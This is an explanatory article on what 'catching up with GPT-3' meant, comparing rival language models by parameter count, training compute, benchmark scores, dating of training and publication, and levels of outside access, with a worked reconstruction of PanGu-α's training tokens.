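# What counted as catching up with GPT-3: model size, training compute, test scores and access

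## GPT-3 and the models compared with it

GPT-3 is a language model, a computer program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The American company OpenAI published it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described a neural network with 175 billion adjustable weights, ten times as many as any earlier language model of its type. It could translate sentences, answer trivia questions and do short sums when given only a few worked examples in its input. Over the next two years, companies and research groups in several countries announced language models of similar or greater size, and many of the announcements compared them with GPT-3 by number of weights alone. Whether any of these models had caught up with GPT-3, and how long it took, depends on the measure used.

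### What GPT-3 consisted of

A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions whose result depends on stored numbers, called parameters. The straight line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b, and changing either one moves the line. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to improve the network's predictions, and afterwards they stay fixed. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (174.6 billion by the paper's more exact count), spread over 96 layers. In *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, part of a set of case studies for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Cottier (2022) calculated that these parameters take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The best machine-learning chip he knew of at the time, Nvidia's A100, had 80 gigabytes of memory, so just running the model took several chips.

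Text enters the model as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A tokenizer, the program that splits the text, might divide "unhelpful" into "un", "help" and "ful" and leave "dog" whole. GPT-3's vocabulary has around 50,000 entries, while that of Jurassic-1, a later model from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, has 250,000, according to MultiLingual's *AI21 Labs Launches Language Model, One of the Largest to Date*. HyperCLOVA, a model from the South Korean internet company Naver, uses a tokenization designed for Korean, according to *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?* (2021). A larger or better-fitted vocabulary generally splits the same page into fewer tokens, so a billion tokens from one developer is not quite the same amount of text as a billion from another.

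OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. It drew them from a collection of about 499 billion, made up of filtered pages from Common Crawl (a public archive of the web), a second set of web pages, two sets of books, and English Wikipedia. The researchers sampled more often from the sources they considered better, so the training run went through Wikipedia 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The number of tokens a run processes is therefore different from the size of the text collection. About 93% of GPT-3's text, by word count, was English.

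At every position in the training text, the model gives a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The penalty for that position is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really came next: 0.69 if the probability was one half, 2.30 if it was one tenth. The training loss is the average penalty over N tokens,

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the parameters and the sum runs over all positions n. Lower is better. Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss, which they call perplexity. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, the uncertainty of a guess among ten equally likely continuations. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of text older than the modern internet, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 with no training for the task, against a previous best of 35.8 under that condition. Since the loss is an average per token, two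 values compare only if both models had the same text and the same tokenizer.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in the final training run. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Brown and colleagues put GPT-3's total at about 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, which they calculated from the numbers of parameters and tokens. A machine performing a million billion operations every second would need 3,640 days, or almost ten years, to do that many. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster of Nvidia V100 chips that Microsoft supplied.

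GPT-3 is also a dense model, which means that all its parameters take part in processing every token. In a sparse model, also known as a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing component sends each token through only some of many parallel blocks. Suppose a sparse model has 64 blocks of ten billion parameters and each token passes through one of them. Its developer can announce 640 billion parameters, yet each token meets only ten billion, and the cost of processing it follows the smaller number. (Brown and colleagues use "sparse" in another sense as well. Some of GPT-3's layers relate each token only to nearby ones, a shortcut that leaves the model dense in the meaning used for parameter counts.)

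### Testing by prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually applied a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which meant training it further, typically on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues instead left the model's parameters unchanged and put the examples in its prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt for translation might be "sea → mer, house → maison, dog →", which the model should continue with "chien". In this method, called few-shot evaluation, the researchers typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as fitted into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 can process at once. One-shot evaluation allows a single example, and zero-shot evaluation allows an instruction but no examples. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers took the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

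The method accounts for much of the interest in GPT-3. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021), a technical report on a Chinese model of similar design, called GPT-3 "revolutionary" for applications because users no longer had to label many examples and retrain a model for each new task.

GPT-3's scores depend on how many examples the prompt includes. On LAMBADA, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, the same model got 76.2% right with no examples (zero-shot), 72.5% with one (one-shot) and 86.4% with several (few-shot). A rival that scored 80% would be ahead of GPT-3's zero-shot and one-shot results but behind its few-shot result.

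No single score represents GPT-3's performance either. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, its few-shot average was 71.8. That was slightly better than the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a much smaller model fine-tuned for the tasks, and far below the 89.0 of the best fine-tuned system. GPT-3 came close to the record on one of the tasks, COPA, which tests reasoning about causes and effects. On another, WiC, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, while random guessing gives 50%. OpenAI later offered versions of GPT-3 trained further to follow instructions, and their scores differ from those of the May 2020 model.

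### Why size looked like ability

Brown and colleagues trained eight models, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The models differed only in their dimensions and a few training settings, and each processed 300 billion tokens. The following few-shot scores, all percentages, come from the paper's appendix. TriviaQA is a set of trivia questions that the model must answer without reference documents. ANLI is a deliberately difficult test of whether one sentence follows from another, and guessing gives about 33%.

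| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | Two-digit addition | ANLI, round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.25 × 10^20 | 50.2 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 32.1 |
| 350 million | 6.41 × 10^20 | 56.2 | 16.3 | 4.1 | 32.5 |
| 760 million | 1.37 × 10^21 | 56.8 | 26.5 | 3.5 | 30.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 2.38 × 10^21 | 60.0 | 32.1 | 4.5 | 32.5 |
| 2.7 billion | 4.77 × 10^21 | 64.3 | 42.3 | 8.9 | 33.5 |
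| 6.7 billion | 1.20 × 10^22 | 63.6 | 51.6 | 11.9 | 33.1 |
| 13 billion | 2.31 × 10^22 | 66.9 | 57.5 | 55.5 | 33.3 |
| 175 billion | 3.14 × 10^23 | 73.2 | 71.2 | 100.0 | 36.8 |

TriviaQA scores rise with model size, which suggests that larger models store more knowledge. SuperGLUE scores also rise, with one small dip. Addition scores hardly change until 13 billion parameters and are perfect at 175 billion, while on ANLI only the largest model scores above chance. No model was trained at a size between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the table cannot show where in that range the improvements appear.

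Brown and colleagues write that language models had grown from 100 million parameters to 1.5 billion and eventually 17 billion, and that each increase had brought better text or better scores. They also found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as training compute grew, and that the curve continued for another two orders of magnitude with only small deviations. Zeng and colleagues concluded from GPT-3 that performance on many tasks "improves steadily as the size of the GPT model grows".

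The experiment supports that lesson only for models that are alike in everything else. OpenAI trained every model on the same number of tokens, so compute rose in proportion to parameters. Both were 13.6 times greater for the largest model than for the 13-billion-parameter one. The results therefore cannot be used to separate the effect of a larger network from the effect of more computation. All eight models also shared a text source and a tokenizer, and the same team tested them. The table could not be used to predict how a 200-billion-parameter model would perform if another developer trained it on different text and for a different number of tokens.

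### The rivals

Developers nonetheless promoted their models by parameter count. In its release on HyperCLOVA, Naver compared the model's 204 billion parameters with GPT-3's 175 billion and called parameters "the key to machine learning algorithms". AI21 Labs introduced Jumbo, the largest version of Jurassic-1, as "slightly larger than OpenAI's GPT-3". Reporters also ranked models by size. VentureBeat's *AI21 Labs trains a massive language model to rival OpenAI's GPT-3* reported that Jumbo had 3 billion more parameters than GPT-3 but fewer than PanGu-α, HyperCLOVA and the Chinese model Wu Dao 2.0.

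The table lists the models most often compared with GPT-3, in order of announcement. The counts come from the developers' headlines and are not always the most exact or best documented figures.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Headline parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |
| Switch Transformer (sparse) | Google | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | April 2021 | 200 billion |
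| HyperCLOVA | Naver | May 2021 | 204 billion |
| Wu Dao 2.0 (sparse) | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | June 2021 | 1.75 trillion |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | August 2021 | 178 billion |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | September 2021 | 245 billion |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion |
| GLaM (sparse) | Google | December 2021 | 1.2 trillion |
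| OPT-175B | Meta AI | May 2022 | 175 billion |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | 176 billion |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | August 2022 | 130 billion |

VentureBeat's ranking put Wu Dao 2.0, a sparse model, on the same scale as the dense models. Some observers already objected to such comparisons. *New GPT-3 competitor*, a forum post on the launch of Jurassic-1, excluded the existing models with far more parameters than GPT-3 because they were mixtures of experts or their parameters were only word embeddings (the stored numbers that represent each vocabulary entry). It argued that these models had needed much less compute and were less powerful than a dense model such as GPT-3.

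GLM-130B has fewer parameters than GPT-3, but *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Rethink Priorities' summary of Cottier's case studies, still counts it as "GPT-3-like" because Cottier's definition doesn't include parameter count. To qualify, a model must be dense, must have learned to predict text from left to right, and must have used at least 10^23 FLOP in training. Unlike the other models in the table, OPT-175B was Meta AI's attempt to replicate GPT-3, that is, to train a model with the same design and performance. Cottier classes the earlier GPT-3-like models as incremental research that made relatively small changes to existing methods.

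### Lag as a clock

A rival's lag behind GPT-3 is the time between GPT-3 reaching a stated milestone and the rival reaching the same one. Its length depends on which events mark the start and end, and on how close to GPT-3 counts as level.

Rethink Priorities counts from GPT-3's publication in May 2020. It gives 7 months until a developer had produced a better model, Gopher, and 23 months until the first successful replication, OPT-175B. The 7 months end in December 2020, when, by Cottier's dating, DeepMind had produced Gopher. DeepMind announced the model a year later, so counting to the announcement would give 19 months. OpenAI had produced GPT-3 before publishing it, so counting from the production of GPT-3 to the production of Gopher would give more than 7 months.

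Sources differ even on the month HyperCLOVA was announced. *Naver unveils first 'hyperscale' AI platform*, a Korean news report of the launch, and Baek (2023), in *HyperCLOVA X learns Korean language 6,500 times more than ChatGPT*, both give May 2021. VentureBeat's *Naver's large language model is powering shopping recommendations* gives June. The difference is a noticeable share of a twelve-month lag behind GPT-3, though it hardly matters for a two-year lag.

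For a replication, Cottier requires scores within 2% of the original's on the same benchmarks, a margin he describes as "somewhat arbitrary". GPT-3's own SuperGLUE average differed by about 2% between the development questions, which researchers use while preparing a test, and the official test questions (73.2 and 71.8). The compute threshold of 10^23 FLOP is also loose, at roughly a third of what GPT-3 used, although in the database behind the study Cottier describes a GPT-3-like model more briefly as one with compute "comparable to or greater than GPT-3".

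Catching up with GPT-3 could be measured by date, parameter count, training compute, benchmark scores or access. The date comparison is the number of months between an event in GPT-3's history, such as its training or publication, and the same event for the rival. A rival matches GPT-3 in parameter count when its model has at least 175 billion parameters, and in training compute when its final training run has used at least 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. It matches GPT-3 on benchmarks when its scores are equal, within a stated margin, on the same tests under the same conditions. A rival's model meets the access measure only once people outside the company or group that built it can use it, whether through a paid service or by downloading its parameters.

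## Dates of training, announcement, publication and access

A language model can be dated by at least four events: its developer finishes training it, announces it, publishes a technical report and lets outsiders use it. These events can be more than a year apart, and a developer may skip any of them except the first. Much of the disagreement over how long other developers took to catch up with GPT-3 comes from comparing one kind of date for GPT-3 with another kind for the rival model.

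The end of training is the best date for when a developer had the know-how to build a model, because by then it had brought together the chips, the text and the engineering skill. Outsiders usually learn this date much later, if at all, and have only the developer's word for it. An announcement makes the model publicly known, so competitors, customers and governments can react, but a company can announce a model that no outsider has tested or that it has not finished testing itself. A technical report makes claims easier to verify because other researchers can see which tests the developer ran and under what conditions, although they cannot repeat the tests without the model. The date of access shows when outsiders could use the model, but it depends on commercial plans and worries about misuse as well as on what the developer can build, so a late date may reflect caution.

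### GPT-3's own dates

Cottier's best guess is that OpenAI finished training the 175-billion-parameter model in October 2019, seven months before it published the paper. He has little confidence in the exact month, but the evidence for a long gap is stronger. He quotes a senior member of OpenAI who told the researcher Toby Shevlane that "GPT-3 existed for a long time before the paper came out" and that the gap lasted months.

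The paper appeared on 28 May 2020 and was also the announcement. According to Cottier, OpenAI made the announcement deliberately boring and left out the blog post that normally accompanies its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak until 11 July, then rose steeply and peaked in the week of 19 July. By then, people with early access were posting examples on Twitter of the model writing working code. Wide publicity therefore began seven or eight weeks after the paper and came from people using the model.

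Those people had access because OpenAI (2020) had opened a private beta on 11 June, two weeks after the paper. It offered GPT-3 through an API (application programming interface), which let customers' software send text to the model and receive its continuation. Early users included the companies Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. The beta was free for its first two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). A separate programme for academics had tens of thousands of applicants and began with very few researchers. In September OpenAI (2020) agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft for Microsoft's own products and services.

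By March 2021, more than 300 applications used GPT-3, and the service produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Tens of thousands of developers were building on it, and others were on a waiting list. OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries on 18 November 2021 (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021). OpenAI also continued to review customers' applications before they went live.

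GPT-3's access date could therefore be June 2020 or November 2021. These dates are 17 months apart, nearly as long as the gap between the GPT-3 and Gopher papers. The product also changed during that time. OpenAI wrote in 2020 that it was constantly upgrading the technology behind the API, and by the time the waiting list ended, the service included the Instruct Series, the versions trained to follow instructions.

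### Gopher: 7, 14 or 19 months

DeepMind trained Gopher for 920 hours, or about 38 days, in November and December 2020, using 4,096 of Google's TPUv3 chips at a Google data centre in Georgia. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) gives the dates, chip count and location in an appendix on computing use. The paper's model card, a standard summary sheet, gives the model date as December 2020, which Cottier takes to be the month training finished. The paper came out in December 2021.

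These two dates are 7 and 19 months after GPT-3's paper, though the second lag is closer to 18 full months because the paper came out at the end of May. The 7-month lag is measured to a date a year before DeepMind made Gopher public, but it starts from GPT-3's paper, so it leaves out the months when OpenAI had GPT-3 and the public had not heard of it.

The table shows the lag in calendar months for each pair of events. It uses Cottier's guess of October 2019 for the end of GPT-3's training, and includes OPT-175B, Meta AI's replication of GPT-3, for contrast. Meta AI finished training OPT-175B about four months before it published the model's paper in May 2022.

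| GPT-3 event | Rival's event | Gopher | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training ends (October 2019) | Training ends | 14 | 27 |
| Paper (May 2020) | Paper | 19 | 24 |
| Paper (May 2020) | Training ends | 7 | 20 |
| Training ends (October 2019) | Paper | 26 | 31 |
| First outside use (June 2020) | First outside use | no date | 23 |

Only the first, second and last rows compare like events. The training lag and the publication lag differ because developers take different amounts of time to publish. If d is the number of months between the end of a model's training and its paper, then

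publication lag = training lag + (d of the rival − d of GPT-3).

Gopher's publication lag behind GPT-3 is 14 + (12 − 7) = 19 months, and OPT-175B's is 27 + (4 − 7) = 24 months. DeepMind took longer to publish than OpenAI had, so publication dates make it look further behind than it was in training. Meta AI published faster, so it looks closer than it was. Both training lags could be wrong by some months. Cottier's 90% confidence intervals for his model dates are between one and eight months wide. Those for Gopher and OPT-175B are at the narrow end, so most of the uncertainty comes from GPT-3.

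### How long the papers were held back

Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimates that OpenAI delayed GPT-3's paper by four months and DeepMind delayed Gopher's by nine. The papers came out seven and twelve months after training, and he counts as delay everything beyond the roughly three months he allows for testing a model and writing the paper. If both developers had published as soon as he thinks they could, the publication lag would have been 19 + 4 − 9 = 14 months, the same as the training lag. This match doesn't independently confirm his estimates, because he made the same allowance for both papers.

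Shevlane has stronger evidence about motive for GPT-3. The OpenAI staff member who spoke to him said outright that the company had delayed the paper. The staff member described the delay as one way OpenAI could address the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do), though it was too short to make much difference. They also recalled that waiting was stressful because another group might have published first.

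Geoffrey Irving, the Gopher paper's last-named author, told Cottier that DeepMind withheld the model's weights (its parameters), training code and text collection to reduce the spread of things that could cause harm unless researchers did more to make them behave as intended. Cottier speculates that DeepMind held back the paper for the same reason.

The three-month allowance is his intuition and may be too short for Gopher, since Meta AI needed four months for OPT-175B. Rae and colleagues tested Gopher on 152 tasks, 62 of them from BIG-bench, a collection newer than the text they had trained the model on. They also discuss Jurassic-1, which AI21 Labs announced in August 2021, and Megatron-Turing NLG, which Microsoft and Nvidia announced that October, so they were still revising the paper at least ten months after training ended. They may have finished a draft early, kept it back and updated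 it, or they may have been working on the tests. It is safer to treat the nine months as time DeepMind could have saved with a quicker, shorter paper than as a known period of secrecy.

The long testing period also affects the claim that DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 by December 2020. DeepMind had trained the model by then, but most of the evidence that it was better came from tests that its researchers reported a year later. The training date is the right one for when DeepMind was able to build such a model, but it is too early for when anyone could have known how good the model was.

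### HyperCLOVA: announcement and paper

HyperCLOVA's announcement and paper, unlike Gopher's, concern models of different sizes. Naver announced HyperCLOVA in May 2021, 12 months after GPT-3's paper, and gave its size as 204 billion parameters. *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, which Naver's researchers published later in 2021, evaluated a model with 82 billion parameters.

Naver announced a 204-billion-parameter HyperCLOVA in May, but the paper's scores are for a smaller model. Cottier counts HyperCLOVA as the first GPT-3-like model made public after GPT-3, which is reasonable if the question is when competitors learned that a second company was working at that scale. The paper does not establish when readers could check how well the larger model performed. The smaller model may have been useful, but its scores are weak evidence about the larger one, which Naver may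 have trained for longer or for less time. Combining the May date, the 204 billion parameters and the paper's scores under one name would attribute the smaller model's scores to the larger one, for which no one had published results.

In their survey of models since GPT-3, Rae and colleagues distinguished existing models from announced ones. They listed Jurassic-1 as existing and compared Gopher with it on many texts. They described the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG as "announced", with tentative performance numbers.

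### Grades of access

The date on which a rival caught up with GPT-3 depends on the level of access required. The table groups models by level of access where the terms are reasonably clear.

| Grade | What an outsider can do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| None | Read about the model | Gopher, PanGu-α (200 billion parameters) |
| Private partners | Use the model if the developer selects them | GPT-3 (June 2020) |
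| Paid API | Sign up and send prompts | Jurassic-1 Jumbo (August 2021), GPT-3 (November 2021), Yuan 1.0 |
| Weights on request | Download the parameters once the developer approves | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
| Weights for anyone | Download the parameters without asking | BLOOM (July 2022), perhaps GLM-130B (August 2022) |

AI21 Labs announced Jurassic-1 and opened an API to it in August 2021, 14 months after OpenAI's first private users got access to GPT-3. Cottier noted in 2022 that anyone could sign up for AI21's service and use it free at the entry level. If those terms applied from the launch, a developer without connections could use Jurassic-1 Jumbo three months before OpenAI dropped its waiting list for GPT-3. This gap reflects the companies' approaches to access rather than their technical ability. AI21 Labs sells access to models and needed customers, while OpenAI had chosen to admit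 users gradually.

OpenAI had several reasons for offering an API and keeping the weights. It said that sales would help pay for its research, and that few organisations other than big companies could run such large models. It could also cut off a customer who misused the service, but could not take back published weights. Inspur took a similar approach with Yuan 1.0. Cottier knew of no GPT-3-like model before OPT-175B whose weights people outside the developing organisation could obtain, so Megatron-Turing NLG did not reach either of the two highest grades in that period. His definition excludes the sparse Switch Transformer, which Google published openly. Anyone who accepts that model as a rival to GPT-3 would have to date open weights to well before BLOOM.

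HyperCLOVA is hard to place in the table. Naver used it for shopping recommendations, so the public saw its output in a finished product. But this did not let them send the model their own prompts, which a researcher would need to do to compare it with GPT-3.

Outsiders got only partial access to PanGu-α. Peng Cheng Laboratory (PCNL), a Chinese state-backed institute, led the project with Huawei and Peking University. PCNL's *PanGu-α Introduction* provides download links for versions with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters, but not for the headline 200-billion-parameter version. The largest model's files came to about a terabyte, and it needed 64 of Huawei's Ascend chips to run, while the smaller ones needed 8. The team had not finished evaluating it, and PCNL reports results only for the two smaller models. Outsiders could study the team's methods and test working Chinese language models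 with up to 6.5% of the announced parameters, but they could not check whether the 200-billion-parameter model matched GPT-3.

Meta AI released OPT-175B's weights to researchers who applied and had at least one relevant publication. Cottier estimates that about 1,000 people could qualify, with a 90% interval of 200 to 3,000. Anyone could download BLOOM's weights. Rethink Priorities writes in one place that downloading GLM-130B's weights requires approval and in another that anyone can download them.

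The grades rank how much control outsiders have over a model, not how many people use it. Someone with the weights can retrain the model, study its internal workings and run it without limits on output. Yet GPT-3's API had tens of thousands of developers in March 2021, many times the number who could qualify for OPT-175B's weights a year later. The API is easier to use but costs more per word. Rethink Priorities roughly estimates that generating 150 million English words would cost $4,000 through OpenAI's API and $240 in computing for someone running BLOOM independently. Running BLOOM would require a very strong computer science graduate with some training in language processing and three months to prepare, while using the API requires almost no skill. The API might be more useful to a small business, but a researcher who wants to examine the network would need the weights.

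### Models that nobody announced

Public dates leave out models that developers keep private. In a forum discussion of Cottier's study, one commenter guessed that the AI developer Anthropic had matched GPT-3 internally by mid-2021, about six months after the company began. The commenter based this on Anthropic's staff, which included people who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI, and offered no test scores or documents. If the guess is right, Anthropic matched GPT-3 about 13 months after GPT-3's paper, but a list of announcements would have no entry for that date. The commenter also regarded this as a different sort of diffusion, because these people would be repeating their own work.

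Cottier thought it less than 50% likely that another developer had a model like GPT-3 at almost the same time as OpenAI and kept quiet to avoid appearing second. He reasoned that such a developer would probably have extended the work and published within six months, which nobody did. DeepMind's twelve-month gap between training Gopher and publishing its paper weakens this argument. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, told him that laboratories like Google had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI, but that she did not know whether it would have been a priority. Her remark shows that Google could have had an unannounced model of that size, but it is not evidence that Google did. Cottier also allows that intelligence agencies might have trained such a model in secret, though he knows of no case.

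Competitors may hear of a model before the public does. People at two leading AI developers told Cottier informally that such news sometimes leaks between laboratories. He also points to a 2020 article that seems to describe OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or early work on it, 11 months before the company announced it. If a competitor hears such news, the announcement date is too late a starting point for measuring how long it took to catch up.

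The start of DeepMind's effort is hard to date. Irving moved there from OpenAI in October 2019, and told Cottier that the people who worked on Gopher had begun scaling up language models soon after he arrived. He added that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push", but did not make clear whether he meant early knowledge of the model, the paper or the publicity of July 2020. Because the work had begun before GPT-3's paper came out, neither the 7 months from that paper to the end of Gopher's training nor the 19 months to Gopher's paper measures how long DeepMind took to react to GPT-3.

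## Parameter count

Nearly every developer that announced a rival to GPT-3 gave a parameter count, and outsiders can check that number against the model's published dimensions. GPT-3 and its dense rivals are transformers, networks with a stack of near-identical layers. If a layer represents each token by d numbers, it normally holds about 12d² parameters. About 4d² of them relate tokens to one another (the attention part), and the other 8d² process each token separately (the feed-forward part). A vocabulary of V entries adds V × d parameters, so a model with L layers has about

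P ≈ 12 · L · d² + V · d.

GPT-3 has 96 layers, a width d of 12,288 and about 50,000 vocabulary entries, which gives 174.6 billion parameters. The largest PanGu-α has 64 layers, a width of 16,384 and 40,000 entries, which gives 206.8 billion. Zeng and colleagues call this model PanGu-α 200B but report 207.0 billion parameters, which makes it about 19% larger than GPT-3.

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers can usually work out a parameter count from the architecture even when the developer doesn't state it, while estimates of training compute are less certain. But this calculation doesn't take training into account, because a network has all its parameters before training starts, when they are still random numbers and its output is gibberish.

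### The argument from size

Developers and reporters who ranked models by size reasoned that a language model's ability rises with its number of parameters, so a rival with at least as many parameters as GPT-3 was at least as capable.

The evidence that ability rises with size came largely from families of models that differed in little but size, such as OpenAI's eight versions of GPT-3. A similar parameter count therefore suggests similar ability only if the rival also resembles GPT-3 in its training text, amount of training and dense design, which can't be inferred from the count.

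Zeng and colleagues' results show clear differences in ability between two Chinese models with 2.6 billion parameters each, their smallest PanGu-α and the earlier CPM. On 16 Chinese-language tasks in the few-shot setting, PanGu-α scored higher on 13 according to the published table (the text says 14). On WebQA, a set of factual questions that the model must answer from memory, PanGu-α scored 33.9 out of 100 for overlap with the correct answers, against 12.2 for CPM. CPM did better at sorting news headlines by topic, with 70.2% against 63.6%. Zeng and colleagues suppose that PanGu-α did better overall mainly because its training text was larger and more varied, but they did not test this by training both models on the same text.

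The amount of training also varied among models larger than GPT-3. Inspur's Yuan 1.0 has 245.7 billion parameters, 41% more than GPT-3, but trained on 180 billion tokens, 40% fewer, according to *Compute-intensive models*, an online database of large training runs. BLOOM is almost exactly GPT-3's size and trained on more tokens, 366 billion. Its training text covers 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages, while GPT-3's was about 93% English, so a test in English would measure only part of what BLOOM had learned.

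### PanGu-α as the "Chinese GPT-3"

PanGu-α was the first dense model with a reported parameter count above GPT-3's, and the trade press compared the two in April 2021. VentureBeat's headline was *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*, but the article said only that the model "might be" the equivalent. AI Business' *Huawei has created the world's largest Chinese language model* noted that 207 billion parameters made it larger than GPT-3. The French site ActuIA, in *Focus on PanGu-Alpha, the language model built with 25 billion more parameters*, called it "almost equivalent to GPT-3".

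The developers published much less about the largest model's abilities than these descriptions suggest. They gave the following validation perplexities for its three versions, measured on text sampled from Common Crawl.

| PanGu-α version | Final training loss | Validation perplexity | Few-shot task scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 billion | 2.64 | 19.33 | Yes |
| 13 billion | 2.58 | 17.69 | Yes |
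| 207 billion | 2.49 | 15.59 | No |

Perplexity fell with size, so the largest model predicted Chinese web text best. All three models' losses were still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues concluded that the models were "still under-trained". The largest model's perplexity of 15.59 cannot be compared with GPT-3's because the text and the tokenizer were different.

The other published evidence about the 207-billion-parameter model is a selection of its writing. Zeng and colleagues found it particularly good at classical poems and couplets, summaries, dialogue and fiction, and judged roughly 90% of its output in these genres acceptable. They also printed its long answers to questions from a Chinese website and noted that these contained irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. The examples show that the model could write fluent Chinese, but they do not provide a score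 that can be compared with GPT-3's.

The few-shot tests covered only the two smaller models. The 13-billion-parameter version scored about 3 points higher on average than the 2.6-billion one. The overlap score on WebQA rose from 33.8 to 41.2, but accuracy on CMNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, fell from 51.2% to 46.2%. Predicting the largest model's scores from this trend would mean extrapolating across a 16-fold increase in size. GPT-3's results show that this is unsafe, because between 13 and 175 billion parameters its addition score rose sharply while its SuperGLUE average rose only modestly.

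Even with a full set of few-shot scores, language would have remained a problem, because all of PanGu-α's tests were in Chinese. As was typical for Chinese models at the time, Zeng and colleagues compared the model with CPM and not with GPT-3. *Trends in China's LLMs*, a survey of 26 large models by the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that developers had trained many of them only on Chinese data and tested them only on Chinese benchmarks.

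The phrase "Chinese-language equivalent" can mean that PanGu-α handles Chinese at least as well as GPT-3 does, which would be a low bar because OpenAI trained GPT-3 mostly on English. It can also mean that PanGu-α performs as well in Chinese as GPT-3 does in English, which would require matched tests in the two languages. According to GovAI, Baidu and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence got around the language barrier in image generation by translating captions so that they could compare their systems with OpenAI's DALL-E.

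### How many tokens PanGu-α processed

VentureBeat reported one reason to doubt that the models were equivalent. It wrote that GPT-3 had trained on 499 billion tokens and PanGu-α on only 40 billion, and suggested that PanGu-α was undertrained by comparison. But GPT-3's training run used 300 billion tokens, and 499 billion is the size of its full text collection. PanGu-α would therefore have had about one-seventh of GPT-3's training text, rather than one-twelfth.

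The 40 billion is harder to confirm. VentureBeat gave no source for it. ActuIA printed the same pair of numbers, including the mistaken 499 billion, so it probably copied them and does not count as a second witness. The training settings in Zeng and colleagues' report imply about ten times as many tokens. For their graph of training loss, they define the number of training tokens as steps × batch size × sequence length. A step is one adjustment of the parameters, and the batch size is the number of text sequences that the model processes in each step. Every sequence had 1,024 tokens. The largest model's run had two phases of 130,000 steps each, with the batch size halved in the second phase:

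130,000 × 2,048 × 1,024 ≈ 273 billion

130,000 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 136 billion

The total is 409 billion tokens, more than GPT-3 processed. The same formula gives 37 billion tokens for the 2.6-billion-parameter model and 88 billion for the 13-billion-parameter model.

A separate table in the report lists the text sources for the largest model, with the number of tokens in each and the number of passes over it during training. Multiplying the two figures for each source and adding the results gives about 318 billion tokens. But some of the token counts seem to include the repeats already. The news collection, for example, takes up 35.5 gigabytes and is listed as 19.8 billion tokens, which is less than two bytes per token, while a single Chinese character normally takes three. Without the double counting, the total is closer to 250 billion. This may be the size of the training set that the team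 prepared, in which case the model could have been trained on only part of it or on the whole set more than once.

| Basis | Tokens processed | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, for comparison | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| PanGu-α, press reports | 40 billion | 0.2 |
| PanGu-α, list of text sources | 250 to 318 billion | 1.2 to 1.5 |
| PanGu-α, training settings | 409 billion | 2.0 |

The developers' own settings would normally be more reliable than an unsourced number in a news article, especially one with other errors. VentureBeat also wrote that PanGu-α had 25 million more parameters than GPT-3, when the headline counts differ by 25 billion, and that GPT-3 was trained only on English text.

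But other evidence favours the lower number. Inspur's paper on Yuan 1.0 gives a training compute figure for PanGu-α that implies roughly 40 billion tokens. Cottier also chose HyperCLOVA as the first GPT-3-like model after GPT-3, even though PanGu-α came out a month earlier, is dense and predicts text from left to right. The most likely explanation is that he believed PanGu-α fell short of his compute threshold. It would have fallen short if trained on 40 billion tokens, but would have passed easily with 250 billion or more.

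The perplexities also fit the lower number better. The largest model had 16 times as many parameters as the 13-billion-parameter version, but its perplexity was only 12% lower. Its training mix should also have helped, because the validation text came from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of that mix and 10% of the smaller model's. If the largest model had also processed nearly five times as many tokens, the gap would probably have been larger.

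The two figures also differ by a factor of about ten, which an extra zero in the table of settings would explain. If each phase had lasted 13,000 steps instead of 130,000, the total would be 40.9 billion tokens, almost exactly the number reported in the press.

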